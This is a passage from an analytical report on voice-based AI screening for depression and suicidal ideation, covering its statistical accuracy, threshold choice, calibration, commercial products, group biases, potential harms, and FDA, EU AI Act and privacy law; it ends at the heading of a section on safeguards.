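A useful baseline needs several recordings. Consider a feature with a test-retest reliability of 0.75, for which the difference between two single recordings usually stays within 1.4 standard deviations when nothing has changed. If the tool averages m recordings for the baseline and n for the follow-up, and the fluctuations are independent, this range becomes

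1.96 × √(1 − 0.75) × √(1/m + 1/n)

With four baseline recordings and one new one, the range is 1.1 standard deviations. With four baseline and four new recordings, it is 0.7, which is smaller than the difference of 0.8 in shimmer between patients and healthy people in Aachen. A tool that records once a week would need a month to collect the four new recordings, which is slow for a patient who is getting worse.

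Some evidence suggests that comparisons within a person still work in a new setting. Some of Mitra and colleagues' German-trained models gave American patients scores that correlated with whether the recording came from admission or discharge. But patients could also sound different at discharge because they had slept or changed medication. Among the Mannheim inpatients, models trained on the earlier half of the recordings did no better than chance on the later half.

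*Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech* analysed 3,151 weekly voice diaries from 284 German-speaking adults, 128 of whom had major depression. Models that used the words explained up to 41% of the variation in BDI-II scores, and adding audio embeddings helped very little. Among the participants with depression, the best single model, also based on words, explained 20%. Much of that 20% could reflect lasting differences between patients, so the study doesn't establish that a tool can track one person's recovery.

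A personal baseline also can't show whether someone was depressed when they made the first recordings. Many people are ill when they start using such a tool, and the software would then treat their depressed voice as normal, so a clinician has to assess each patient at the start. The clinician has to do this again if the patient changes phones, because a new microphone could alter the recordings in a way that looks like a change in mood.

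## Choosing a threshold and counting the errors

A tool can keep its published accuracy at a new clinic and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The number of errors depends on how common the condition is there and on where the clinic sets the threshold.

### Depression in 1,000 people

Maran and colleagues pooled each study's best results and found a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.83. The two figures may come from different versions of a classifier, but this example assumes one tool achieves both. In the 57 studies that reported the share of participants who were depressed, the average was 46% and the range was 21% to 69%. At that average, 460 of 1,000 people are depressed and 540 are not. The tool correctly flags 0.84 × 460 = 386 people and wrongly flags 0.17 × 540 = 92. Its positive predictive value is 386 / (386 + 92), or 81%.

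Now suppose a general practice uses the same tool on 1,000 patients, 8% of whom are depressed.

1. The practice has 80 patients with depression and 920 without.
2. The tool flags 0.84 × 80 = 67 of the depressed patients and misses 13.
3. It also flags 0.17 × 920 = 156 patients who are not depressed.
4. Of the 223 flagged patients, 67 are depressed, which is 30%.

The tool is as accurate as before, but it now has far more healthy people to flag by mistake. For any prevalence,

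predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the pooled worst results, a sensitivity of 0.63 and a specificity of 0.60, the tool finds 50 of the 80 depressed patients, misses 30 and raises 368 false alarms. Only 12% of the people it flags are depressed, compared with 8% of people picked at random.

The better tool clears 777 patients, 13 of whom are depressed, so a vendor could also truthfully advertise that 98% of cleared patients are not depressed. A practice that cleared everyone without screening would be right nearly as often, because 92% of all the patients are not depressed.

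### Prevalence in real settings

The table applies the better pair of figures, 0.84 and 0.83, to 1,000 people from each of five groups. The worldwide rate comes from Maran and colleagues. Kintsugi's developers cite the rate for US adults in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*. The rate in the third row comes from *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021), which combined data on 44,503 people, none recruited in psychiatric settings. The rate for adolescents comes from a national survey by SAMHSA (2026), the US government's mental health and substance abuse agency, and the rate for adults with chronic pain comes from *Prevalence of Depression and Anxiety Among Adults With Chronic Pain*.

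| Group | Depressed | Found | Missed | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.8% | 32 | 6 | 164 | 16% |
| US adults, past year | 8.6% | 72 | 14 | 155 | 32% |
| People in PHQ-9 accuracy studies | 10% | 84 | 16 | 153 | 35% |
| US adolescents, past year | 15.1% | 127 | 24 | 144 | 47% |
| People with chronic pain | 36.7% | 308 | 59 | 108 | 74% |

The past-year rates overstate how many people are depressed on the day of the test. The table also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group, which is unlikely. Pain clinics treat many people who sleep badly or take sedating drugs, and a voice tool could easily flag them even if they are not depressed.

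### Suicidal ideation and later attempts

The classifier in *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans*, which used both voice and words, had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 70%. Suppose 4% of the people screened have suicidal thoughts, or 40 in every 1,000. The classifier would find 34 of them and miss six. It would also flag 30% of the other 960 people, or 288, so 11% of the people it flagged would have suicidal thoughts.

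The 4% prevalence is illustrative. SAMHSA found that 5.3% of US adults and 10.3% of adolescents had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year. Using those rates would raise the predictive value to 14% and 25%, respectively. But the veterans' labels came from the PHQ-9's ninth question, which covers only two weeks and includes passive thoughts of being better off dead, so the prevalence of that label could be higher or lower than SAMHSA's figures. A clinic should use the prevalence of whatever label the developers used.

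In the veterans study, 13 of 120 participants reported suicidal thoughts at the start. The classifier found 11 of them and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 107, so about a quarter of its alarms were correct. The researchers call the 30% false-positive rate high and suggest lowering it by targeting high-risk veterans. Targeting would increase the share of correct alarms, but the tool would still flag about 30% of people without suicidal thoughts.

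Even a person who is correctly flagged may not be in danger. *Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression* cites a study of 841 patients with depression in which the PHQ-9's ninth question flagged 41.1% as at risk of suicide, while a scale designed to assess suicide risk flagged 13.4%. If the same ratio held in the example above, only about 11 of the 322 flagged people would be at risk by the stricter scale.

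Attempts are rarer still, with SAMHSA reporting that 0.9% of adults, or nine in every 1,000, attempted suicide in the past year. Multiplying those nine by the veterans study's 86% would not show how many the classifier would flag, because the 86% is the share of people with suicidal thoughts whom it flagged at about the time they reported them. Someone who makes an attempt next spring may have no such thoughts today.

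Even a tool that detected suicidal ideation perfectly would be a weak predictor of attempts. In the same survey, 13.9 million adults had serious thoughts of suicide and 2.3 million made an attempt. If everyone who made an attempt had also reported serious thoughts, 17% of the people the tool flagged would have made an attempt.

Researchers have tested how accurately algorithms predict later suicidal behaviour from data other than voice, mostly health records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies and excluded any that measured only ideation. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms had a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 95% for self-harm that needed hospital treatment. About 2.1% of patients harmed themselves within a year, so in 1,000 patients an algorithm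 would find ten of 21 cases and raise 49 false alarms. For deaths by suicide, only 6% of alarms were correct. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Voice tools may be more or less accurate, so a vendor would have to measure these figures for its own tool before claiming that it predicts attempts.

### Moving the threshold

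Lowering the threshold finds more cases but also raises more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for a hypothetical tool with an AUC of 0.76, used on 1,000 people, 8% of whom have depression. The tool's scores follow a normal distribution in each group, and people with depression average one standard deviation higher than people without it. Thresholds are given in standard deviations above the average score of people without depression.

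| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 67 | 13 | 460 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 69% | 55 | 25 | 284 | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 84% | 40 | 40 | 146 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 93% | 25 | 55 | 61 | 29% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 avoids about 15 false alarms for each extra missed case. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 avoids fewer than six. The right place to stop depends on how bad each error is. If a false alarm does harm F, a miss does harm M and a person's probability of depression is p, then flagging that person does an expected harm of (1 − p)F and clearing them an expected harm of pM. Flagging is better when

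p > F / (F + M)

A clinic that considers one missed case as bad as nine false alarms should flag anyone whose probability of having the condition is above 10%. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads to a short questionnaire, and much more if it leads to an urgent psychiatric assessment.

Many developers avoid making this judgement themselves by choosing the threshold that maximises Youden's J, as in the veterans study. Maximising J still weighs missed cases against false alarms, but the weights come from the proportion of depressed people in the study rather than from a decision about how much each error matters. With 80 depressed and 920 healthy people, finding one more case adds 1/80 to sensitivity, while one more false alarm takes 1/920 from specificity, so a missed case counts as much as 920/80, or 11.5, false alarms. At 4% prevalence the ratio is 24, and in a study with equal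 groups it is one.

In practice, a clinic may have to set the threshold by how many patients its staff can follow up. Lawton, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Case-finding for depression in primary care (CAIRO)*, put two screening questions about mood and loss of interest on the check-in screens of ten English general practices, and 28.3% of participants answered yes to at least one. Six of the 16 practices they had approached declined because they were worried about how many patients might answer yes. A practice that could follow up only 90 of every 1,000 patients would need the highest threshold in the table, and the tool would then miss 55 of the 80 with depression.

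Developers also have to fix the threshold before they test it. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* looked for the best PHQ-9 cut-off in each of 100 studies. The best cut-offs ranged from 3 to 18. Half of the studies had 28 or fewer people with major depression, so chance alone could move the best cut-off a long way, and voice studies are often as small or smaller.

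A single threshold can also produce different errors in different groups. Kintsugi Voice had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 69% in women, compared with 59% and 84% in men. Its developers suggest it may need better training on men. However, Youden's J is 0.43 for both sexes, so the tool seems to separate people with and without depression about equally well in men and women. The threshold may be too high for men, which would be much easier to fix than the training.

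### What calibration adds

A tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Among 100 people with a score of 20%, about 20 should be depressed. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Good calibration isn't enough on its own, because a tool that gave every patient in the practice a probability of 8% would be right on average but couldn't help identify who is depressed.

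Clinicians need calibrated probabilities because people with the same yes-or-no result can have very different probabilities of depression. For the hypothetical tool, a score x standard deviations above the healthy average multiplies the odds of depression by e^(x − 0.5). With a threshold of 0.5, someone who scores just above the threshold and someone who scores 2 both screen positive, but the first has an 8% probability of depression, the same as before the test, and the second has a 28% probability.

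A score between 0 and 1 is often not a probability. According to the technical appendix to *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Kintsugi Voice's training gave the depressed and non-depressed groups equal weight, as though half of all people were depressed. The paper does not report calibration, but if the scores were well calibrated for such a population, a score at the upper threshold of 0.5631 would mean only about a 10% probability of depression where 8% of people are depressed. The newer *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* produces a raw score that rises with the PHQ-9 total and is not a probability.

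To check calibration, a clinic can group local patients by score and compare each group's average predicted probability of depression with the share who are depressed. It needs enough patients in the high-scoring groups, where errors matter most and patients are fewest.

### The 2025 study and its indeterminate results

The Kintsugi study appeared in a primary-care journal, *Annals of Family Medicine*, but its volunteers came from social media rather than doctors' offices. The US National Science Foundation funded the work. Kintsugi controlled the data and the decision to submit the paper, and three of the authors were employees who owned equity in the company.

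The journal's visual abstract wrongly states that the tool "correctly identified depression in 71% of people who had it". The label was a PHQ-9 score, not a diagnosis, and the 71% excludes the 920 people in the middle band, who got no definite answer. The tool was correct for 2,563 people, which is 72% of those who got a definite answer but only 58% of the 4,456 it assessed.

The paper doesn't give the number of high scorers among the 920 people in the undecided group. A reasonable estimate is 45%, because just over 45% of the whole sample scored high and the undecided group's median score was 9. On that estimate, the tool flagged 57% of all high scorers, cleared 23% and left 20% undecided. The final results depend on what a clinic does with undecided patients.

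| Treatment of undecided patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as published | 71% | 73% |
| Count them as flagged | 77% | 58% |
| Count them as cleared | 57% | 79% |

Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients (8%) would score 10 or more. A clinic that followed up everyone with a flagged or undecided result would see about 446 people and find 62 of the 80. If it followed up only the flagged patients, it would see about 239 and find 45 of the 80.

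An indeterminate band can make a tool look more accurate without improving it. The hypothetical tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 69% when it classifies everyone. Both figures rise to 73% if it gives no answer for the 20% of people nearest the threshold, to 76% if the band covers 35% of people, and to 79% if it covers half.

Developers can choose the width of the indeterminate band. The Depression–Anxiety Model's software has an adjustable "budget" for indeterminate results and excludes people with those results when it calculates sensitivity and specificity. In its slides, Kintsugi defends an indeterminate rate of 35% because answers for the other 65% of patients would still be a 15-fold increase over the 4% of visits that include screening today. This comparison covers only the number of answers, not their accuracy. Any test that a clinic offered to everyone, including a questionnaire,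 would have the same advantage.

Withholding a result can still be good practice if the clinic does something for the people who don't receive one. A buyer should ask for the results calculated in all three ways.

### Giving everyone the PHQ-9

Negeri and colleagues report that a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 when compared with diagnostic interviews by trained clinicians. Among 1,000 people with a depression prevalence of 8%, this cut-off would identify 68 of the 80 people with depression, miss 12 and wrongly flag 138 others, so only 33% of those flagged would have depression. Screening with the PHQ-9 is also controversial. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends depression screening, but its Canadian counterpart and the UK National Screening Committee do not.

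The best pooled results reported for voice are almost as good as the questionnaire's, with 67 cases found and 156 false alarms. But many of the voice studies measured agreement with the PHQ-9 rather than with a diagnosis. If Kintsugi Voice adds no information about the diagnosis beyond the PHQ-9 result, redoing the earlier calculation with 0.85 in place of 0.88 gives it a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.67 for diagnosed depression. Even leaving aside the patients for whom it gives no decision, it would find 52 cases, miss 28 and raise about 305 false alarms, more than twice as many as the questionnaire.

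Voice could still have an advantage if many people don't fill in the form. In the English practices, 3,666 of 8,913 patients with appointments (41%) gave a usable answer to the screening questions. If 41% completed the PHQ-9, it would find about 28 of the 80 cases. A voice tool that analysed everyone's calls could find 52, or about 36 if it lost the same share of recordings to poor audio as Kintsugi's study did. This comparison assumes that patients who skip a questionnaire would agree to have their voices analysed. A nurse who asked the questions in person would probably get more answers than a check-in screen.

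### Voice first, then a questionnaire

Some clinics may prefer to use the voice tool first and give the PHQ-9 only to the people it flags. This reduces the number of questionnaires, but cases can be missed at both stages.

With the best pooled voice results, the voice tool flags 67 of the 80 depressed patients. If the two tests make unrelated errors, the PHQ-9 then identifies 0.85 × 67 = 57 of them, so the clinic misses 13 people at the first stage and ten at the second. The PHQ-9 also cuts false alarms from 156 to 0.15 × 156 = 23, so 71% of the patients flagged by both tests are depressed.

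The voice tool's errors are likely to be related to the questionnaire's when the developers trained the tool to reproduce the questionnaire. The last row of the table is based on Kintsugi Voice's figures, without its indeterminate band, and again on the assumption that the tool's output provides no information about the diagnosis beyond the PHQ-9 result.

| Approach | Questionnaires | Found | Missed | False alarms | Predictive value |
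|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 for everyone | 1,000 | 68 | 12 | 138 | 33% |
| Best pooled voice results, then PHQ-9 | 223 | 57 | 23 | 23 | 71% |
| Kintsugi Voice, then PHQ-9 | 357 | 48 | 32 | 98 | 33% |

In the last row, the predictive value is the same as for the PHQ-9 alone because the voice stage removes 29% of the questionnaire's correct alarms and 29% of its false ones. Leaving out patients at random would also remove equal shares of both. The voice stage saves 643 questionnaires, or about 54 hours of patients' time at five minutes each, but the clinic misses 20 more people with depression.

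A clinic can save much of that time without recording anyone by starting with the PHQ-2, which consists of the PHQ-9's questions about low mood and loss of interest. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a clinical guideline, recommends using the PHQ-2 first and giving the PHQ-9 to people who score 2 or more. This sequence is about as sensitive as the PHQ-9 alone and more specific. A vendor that offers voice analysis as a first stage should therefore compare it with these two questions in the same patients, judging both against a diagnostic interview.

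## Using the tool on real people: harms, safeguards and legal limits

Companies already sell voice analysis for mental health to clinics, insurers, employers and families. In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* described the technique as "not yet ready for use in practice". Three weeks later, the Utah company Canary Speech released a new production version of a model that screens adults for major depression and generalised anxiety disorder.

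### Products in use and products withdrawn

Kintsugi sought authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but ran out of money before getting it. It used the De Novo route, which is for lower-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. Accounts conflict on how far it got. In its slides for an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, Kintsugi refers to "its FDA De Novo submission", but the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) calls the submission "upcoming". The company's founder, Grace Chang, wrote in her farewell letter that Kintsugi had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance" (Chang, in *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*), which a reader could easily take to mean that the FDA had cleared the tool.

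Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, reports that Kintsugi ran out of money while waiting to make its final submission to the FDA. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, puts the company's regulatory spending at $16 million and also reports that it never filed. The FDA therefore neither approved nor rejected the tool. Anyone can now download the open-source model, but speech researcher Nicholas Cummins told Hart that such releases often lack the records of training and testing that regulators expect.

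Karlin and colleagues tested an earlier Ellipsis Health model on calls to a health insurer. The company now sells Sage, an automated caller for healthcare providers and insurers that analyses vocal cues during the conversation and adapts its replies. Its tasks include health risk assessments and follow-up after a hospital stay, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Ellipsis Health banks $45M for AI care manager*. Because Sage uses the voice to guide the conversation, outsiders have no simple score to compare with a diagnosis. The earlier model's results don't show how well Sage interprets a caller's voice.

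Sonde Health sells largely outside the clinic. Its *Unlock the power of voice AI as a vital sign* promises organisations less burnout and staff turnover, and states that its scores accurately identified "high-risk workers". This claim appears under the heading "Sensitivity" without a sensitivity figure. The company's news page lists a partnership aimed at large blue-collar workforces, a $1.2 million US Air Force contract and a deal with the South Korean telecoms company KT. It also describes an app that can passively pick up a user's voice for as long as the app is open (Sonde Health). Sonde has also fitted its software into a Qualcomm platform for earbuds and headsets, according to PureTech Health's *A voice-based artificial intelligence platform to detect changes in health*.

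Canary Speech covers the widest range of settings. Its model card (Canary Speech, 2026) describes a tool that needs 40 seconds of a patient's conversation and returns a result about 15 seconds later. The microphone can be up to three feet from the patient's mouth. At that distance, the gap between voice and room noise is nearly 10 decibels narrower than at 30 centimetres. A related product, Canary Ambient, is available to any clinician on Zoom (Canary Speech) and works with contact-centre software (Canary Speech). In February 2026 the company entered the consumer market by analysing video calls between older people and their families (HLTH, *Canary Speech, JubileeTV Partner to Embed AI Voice Biomarkers in At-Home Care*, 2026).

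In an undated leaflet, Canary Speech reports a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.54 for its anxiety model, so it would flag 46% of people who don't have an anxiety disorder. The leaflet cites a slightly higher sensitivity, 0.74, and the same specificity for the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety form.

Clairity, an app for detecting suicide risk that transcribed and analysed counselling sessions in more than 80 Cincinnati schools, has disappeared. Its maker, Clarigent Health, was a portfolio company of Cincinnati Children's, the hospital that also recorded the adolescents in several of the suicide studies. The Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* (2025) reports that none of the schools had data showing that the app had helped to prevent suicide. Suicide is so rare that a school could hardly have shown this even if the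 app worked. But the newspaper also found no independent evidence for the company's more basic claim that the app could recognise poor mental health.

### An independent test of StressWaves

The insurer Cigna put StressWaves, a voice test for stress, on its public website and described it as "clinical-grade". Cigna states that Ellipsis Health developed the test, that the dataset behind it contains more than 150,000 minutes of speech from over 15,000 adults, and that the test works with varied accents.

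Yawer, Liss and Berisha (2023), in *Reliability and validity of a widely‑available AI tool for assessment of stress*, tested whether the tool gives the same person the same score twice. Sixty adults at Arizona State University took the test twice within ten minutes, in a quiet room and with the same model of headset. The intraclass correlation between the two scores was −0.106, about what random numbers would produce. The 95% interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.15, so even its upper end is far below 0.5, the minimum the researchers had set as acceptable. The tool's ratings of low, moderate or high stress also agreed no better than chance between the two tests.

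The average of each person's two scores correlated at 0.20 with the Perceived Stress Scale, the questionnaire about the past month. The interval is about −0.06 to 0.43, which is consistent with a weak link but not a strong one.

StressWaves lets users choose which question to answer, and all but one of the participants chose a different one the second time. Since the test analyses words as well as sound, the change of topic may have affected the scores, which is a limitation of the experiment. This is a weak defence of the product, because Cigna offered everyone the same choice of questions and recommended retaking the test at regular check-ins. Two of the three researchers also own shares in another speech-analysis company.

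A buyer can repeat this experiment before signing a contract. It requires two recordings from each of about 60 volunteers, but no diagnoses. A tool that fails the experiment can't be accurate, however many voices its developers trained it on.

### Errors that differ between groups

The most detailed figures on group differences come from Kintsugi's validation study. The table adds Youden's J to Mazur and colleagues' published results. All the figures exclude people with indeterminate results.

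| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% | 0.43 |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% | 0.43 |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% | 0.44 |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% | 0.50 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4% | 77.5% | 0.45 |
| Black or African American | 72.4% | 75.9% | 0.48 |
| Hispanic or Latine | 80.3% | 68.6% | 0.49 |
| White | 70.7% | 72.8% | 0.44 |

Older people show the same pattern as men. The tool flags a smaller share of them, whether or not they have a high PHQ-9 score, but it separates high scorers from low scorers at least as well as it does in younger people. A single threshold seems to suit neither group. The difference in specificity between older and younger people is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in sensitivity could be, because the confidence interval implies only about 115 older high scorers.

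As a result, the tool misses 41% of high-scoring men and 26% of high-scoring women, although men are much more likely to die by suicide. Separate thresholds for men and women would even out the miss rates, but a man and a woman with the same score from the tool could then get different results because of their sex. A clinic should discuss this with a lawyer before using separate thresholds.

Imbalanced training data is one likely cause of such gaps. In Bailey and Plumbley's DAIC-WOZ training set, 39% of the women and 22% of the men have depression, so the odds are 0.64 for a woman and 0.28 for a man. If a classifier learns these rates, the evidence from a man's voice must be about 2.3 times as strong for the classifier to give him the same probability of depression as a woman. Kintsugi trained its model on its own recordings, not on DAIC-WOZ, but Mazur and colleagues suspect that the model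 may likewise associate a masculine voice with a lower risk of depression. Women supplied 69.5% of its training recordings.

There is much less evidence on language and accent. Kintsugi describes its software as "language-agnostic" in its slides, but the published study recorded only English. In the small test described earlier, simple classifiers trained on English missed every depressed Mandarin speaker. Mazur and colleagues list the range of accents in their study as a strength but don't report error rates by accent.

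They also collected no information on other illnesses, so their study can't show how well the tool works for someone who stammers or has Parkinson's disease. The results described earlier, from people with multiple sclerosis and from clinics that treat voice and neurological disorders, are discouraging. A clinic should assess such patients another way until the vendor has tested its tool on them.

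### How people come to harm

A false clearance does harm if it stops someone from asking further. Mazur and colleagues consider this risk minimal because their tool only supplements a clinician's judgement, but the risk depends on how the clinician uses the result. Suppose a doctor working alone recognises 50 of every 100 depressed patients, and a tool flags 71 of the 100, independently of which ones the doctor would have noticed. If the doctor follows up everyone whom either the doctor or the tool identifies, about 86 are found. If the doctor uses the tool only to check patients already under suspicion, and drops those it clears, about 36 are found, which is fewer than the doctor would have found alone.

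- A doctor who questions patients as before and also follows up every flag finds 50 + 0.71 × 50, or about 86.
- A doctor who leaves the decision to the tool finds 71.
- A doctor who stops questioning cleared patients, but also dismisses flags that don't fit their own impression, finds 0.50 × 71, or about 36.

The last doctor does worse with the tool than without it. This habit is easy to fall into because a clearance saves time, while an unexpected flag means more work.

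Deferring to a computer's output is called automation bias, a term the law firm Cooley uses in the title of its commentary on recent FDA guidance, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Voice scores encourage this bias more than most outputs do, because a doctor can't check the numbers in a learned embedding. In Kintsugi's slides, clinicians at one customer praise the tool as a "sixth sense", which is a little worrying.

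The harm from a false alarm depends on where it happens. At a doctor's surgery, it may lead to a few extra questions. On a crisis line, it could bring police or an ambulance to the home of someone who only wanted to talk. Wrongly rating a caller as low-risk could move someone in danger down the queue. The best hotline classifier described earlier caught 16 of about 21 high-risk clips, which is far too little evidence for decisions like these. In *Why AI Must Contextualize, Not Automate, Crisis Hotlines*, Kreyling (2026) proposes keeping voice AI off crisis lines and using AI to assemble a patient's background before staff make contact. He is an executive at NeuroFlow, a company with a stake in how health services use AI, but the evidence supports him on keeping voice AI off crisis lines.

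Unlike a questionnaire, voice analysis can also be used on people without their knowledge, because software can score any recorded call. Kintsugi's slides present it as an advantage that the tool is "invisible to the patient" during a telehealth visit, though a clinic could still ask for consent beforehand. Canary Ambient can analyse one or both participants in a conversation, including the agent in a customer-service call, so a call centre could use it to score its own staff. On a family video call, people who haven't agreed to the service may also be speaking.

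Employers and insurers have an interest in knowing who is likely to become ill, and Hart suggests that they could misuse Kintsugi's open model. Chang replies that the organisations with the strongest incentives face the highest barriers, so "the more realistic risk is underuse, not misuse". Her argument is reasonable for a large American insurer with a legal department, but weaker for a small employer that can download the model for free and run it on recorded calls, because an employee who lost a promotion would probably never learn why. Sonde already markets voice analysis for workplace use. A works council or union should ask whether managers see individual scores or only averages, and how small a team an average can cover.

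### Device law in the United States

A company can sell voice analysis without FDA review if the product counts as general wellness. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, allows claims about relaxation or managing stress. A product loses this status if its labelling, advertising, interface or functions include any of the following:

- a named disease or a diagnostic threshold
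- a prompt for specific clinical action
- a claim of clinical accuracy or "medical or clinical grade"
- a stated purpose of screening for, diagnosing, monitoring or managing a disease

The software may still suggest that a user see a professional, as long as it doesn't name a condition or call the result abnormal. The guidance is not legally binding, and the FDA states in it that wellness status is not evidence that a product works.

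By these criteria, a "clinical-grade" stress test would no longer qualify. Canary's family-call product is harder to classify. Its indicators of mood, stress and energy sound like wellness measures, but the FDA expects marketing to match the stated use, and Canary's chief executive, Henry O'Connell, has promoted the technology as a way to intervene earlier in dementia and depression.

Canary's clinical model is explicitly intended to screen for major depression, so it can't be a wellness product. The company calls it clinical decision support, a category that Congress partly exempted from device law in 2016. The exemption has four conditions, and a voice tool would have trouble meeting at least two. One is that the software must not analyse a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the FDA's revised guidance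 generally doesn't treat separate readings, such as routine vital signs, as a pattern, and it describes signal acquisition as continuous or streaming measurement. Forty seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second is 640,000 consecutive readings, which looks much more like streaming. Another condition is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, which they can't do with a score from an embedding.

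The FDA would have to decide any particular case. A buyer should ask for either an FDA authorisation number or the vendor's written argument for an exemption. Under "Regulatory Approval", Canary's model card lists privacy compliance and certificates for information security and AI management, none of which shows that the scores are accurate.

Innolitics argues that Kintsugi might have survived if it had used a wellness label, the decision-support exemption or a disclaimer, as many competitors do. If so, the rules penalised the company that tried to produce the evidence. New rules don't seem imminent. The November 2025 meeting was about generative AI, not voice classifiers, and *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) found no public follow-up from the FDA by late September 2026.

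### The European ban at work and in education

The EU AI Act is much stricter about workplaces. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, which includes the sound of a voice but not a transcript alone.

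Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, looking for depression in employees doesn't count as a medical purpose. The guidelines limit the medical exception to uses such as therapy with approved medical devices, and they give a system for detecting burnout or depression at work as an example of what remains illegal. They don't bind the courts, but a company that sold Sonde's kind of workforce monitoring in the EU would be taking a serious legal risk, and so would a call centre that analysed its agents' moods.

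This ban does not cover a clinic that screens its patients. The Act classes permitted emotion recognition, and AI in many medical devices, as high-risk, and sets duties on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping. Many of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, so a buyer needs to check which date now applies.

### Privacy law

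Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an estimate that someone is depressed is health data, even if it is wrong. Article 9 forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or care provided by a professional bound to secrecy. Regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as freely given, because it is difficult to refuse an employer. The regulation also limits the reuse of data for new purposes, so a company that told callers it was recording "for training and quality" can't simply run a depression classifier on the archive later.

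American law depends more on who holds the recording. HIPAA, the main health privacy law, covers healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors. It usually doesn't cover a consumer app or an employer acting as an employer, so the label "HIPAA compliant" may mean little to a family using the product at home. Washington State's My Health My Data Act fills part of this gap by requiring companies outside HIPAA to get consent for the health data they collect, including inferences about health.

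Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written notice and a signed release before a company collects a voiceprint, with damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The act exempts information captured from patients in a healthcare setting. Whether depression features count as a voiceprint is debatable, but it is harder for a vendor to argue that they don't if its software contains a speaker-recognition program, as Kintsugi Voice did. Since August 2025, Illinois has also barred licensed therapists from letting AI detect emotions or mental states in therapy. A tool that is lawful in a family doctor's office may therefore be illegal in a psychotherapist's office.

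The Americans with Disabilities Act lets employers require medical examinations of current staff only if the examinations are job-related and necessary for the business. A test designed to reveal depression probably counts as a medical examination. The Act allows voluntary wellness programmes, which is one reason vendors present their products that way.

### The developers' case and the missing trial

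The argument for these tools is that doctors screen so few patients that even a mediocre test could find people whom nobody would otherwise have asked about their mental health. Innolitics adds that regulators should count the harm of not having a tool. That is fair, but it assumes the tool would have helped.

In *Vocal Biomarkers*, O'Connell (2026) describes a new mother who told her doctor that she was doing great, while Canary's software put her depression at the top of its scale. She did have postpartum depression. If voice analysis can regularly detect depression that patients don't report, it is worth having. But the chief executive chose this case, and it doesn't show how many other cheerful mothers got the same score and were well, or how many depressed mothers the software missed. The nearest thing to a proper test in this group is Wiley and colleagues' study of a different product,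 Kintsugi's model, which was unreliable in pregnant women.

The other evidence of benefit is mostly commercial. Kintsugi reports that one customer measured a 19-fold return on investment. Sonde states that 40% of its users reported positive changes in lifestyle and behaviour, but mentions no comparison group. Neither result comes from a trial comparing patients whose clinicians had a voice score with patients whose clinicians did not, and no study described in the earlier sections made this comparison. Mazur and colleagues call for research on how well the technology works in clinical use.

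Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 8% of patients are depressed, 40% of depressed patients recover within six months under usual care, and the tool gets an extra 30% of depressed patients treated. If treatment raises the chance of recovery by 15 percentage points, recovery among all depressed patients rises by 0.30 × 15, or 4.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 40% to 44.5%, researchers need about 1,900 depressed patients in each group. At 8% prevalence, that means recruiting more than 23,000 patients per group, and more if they assign whole clinics rather than individual patients to each group.

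A start-up can't easily pay for this trial. Innolitics describes a trap in which companies spend their money on evidence for the FDA and have none left for the evidence insurers want before paying. Public funders could run the trial instead, with a third group screened using the PHQ-2.

### Safeguards worth paying for

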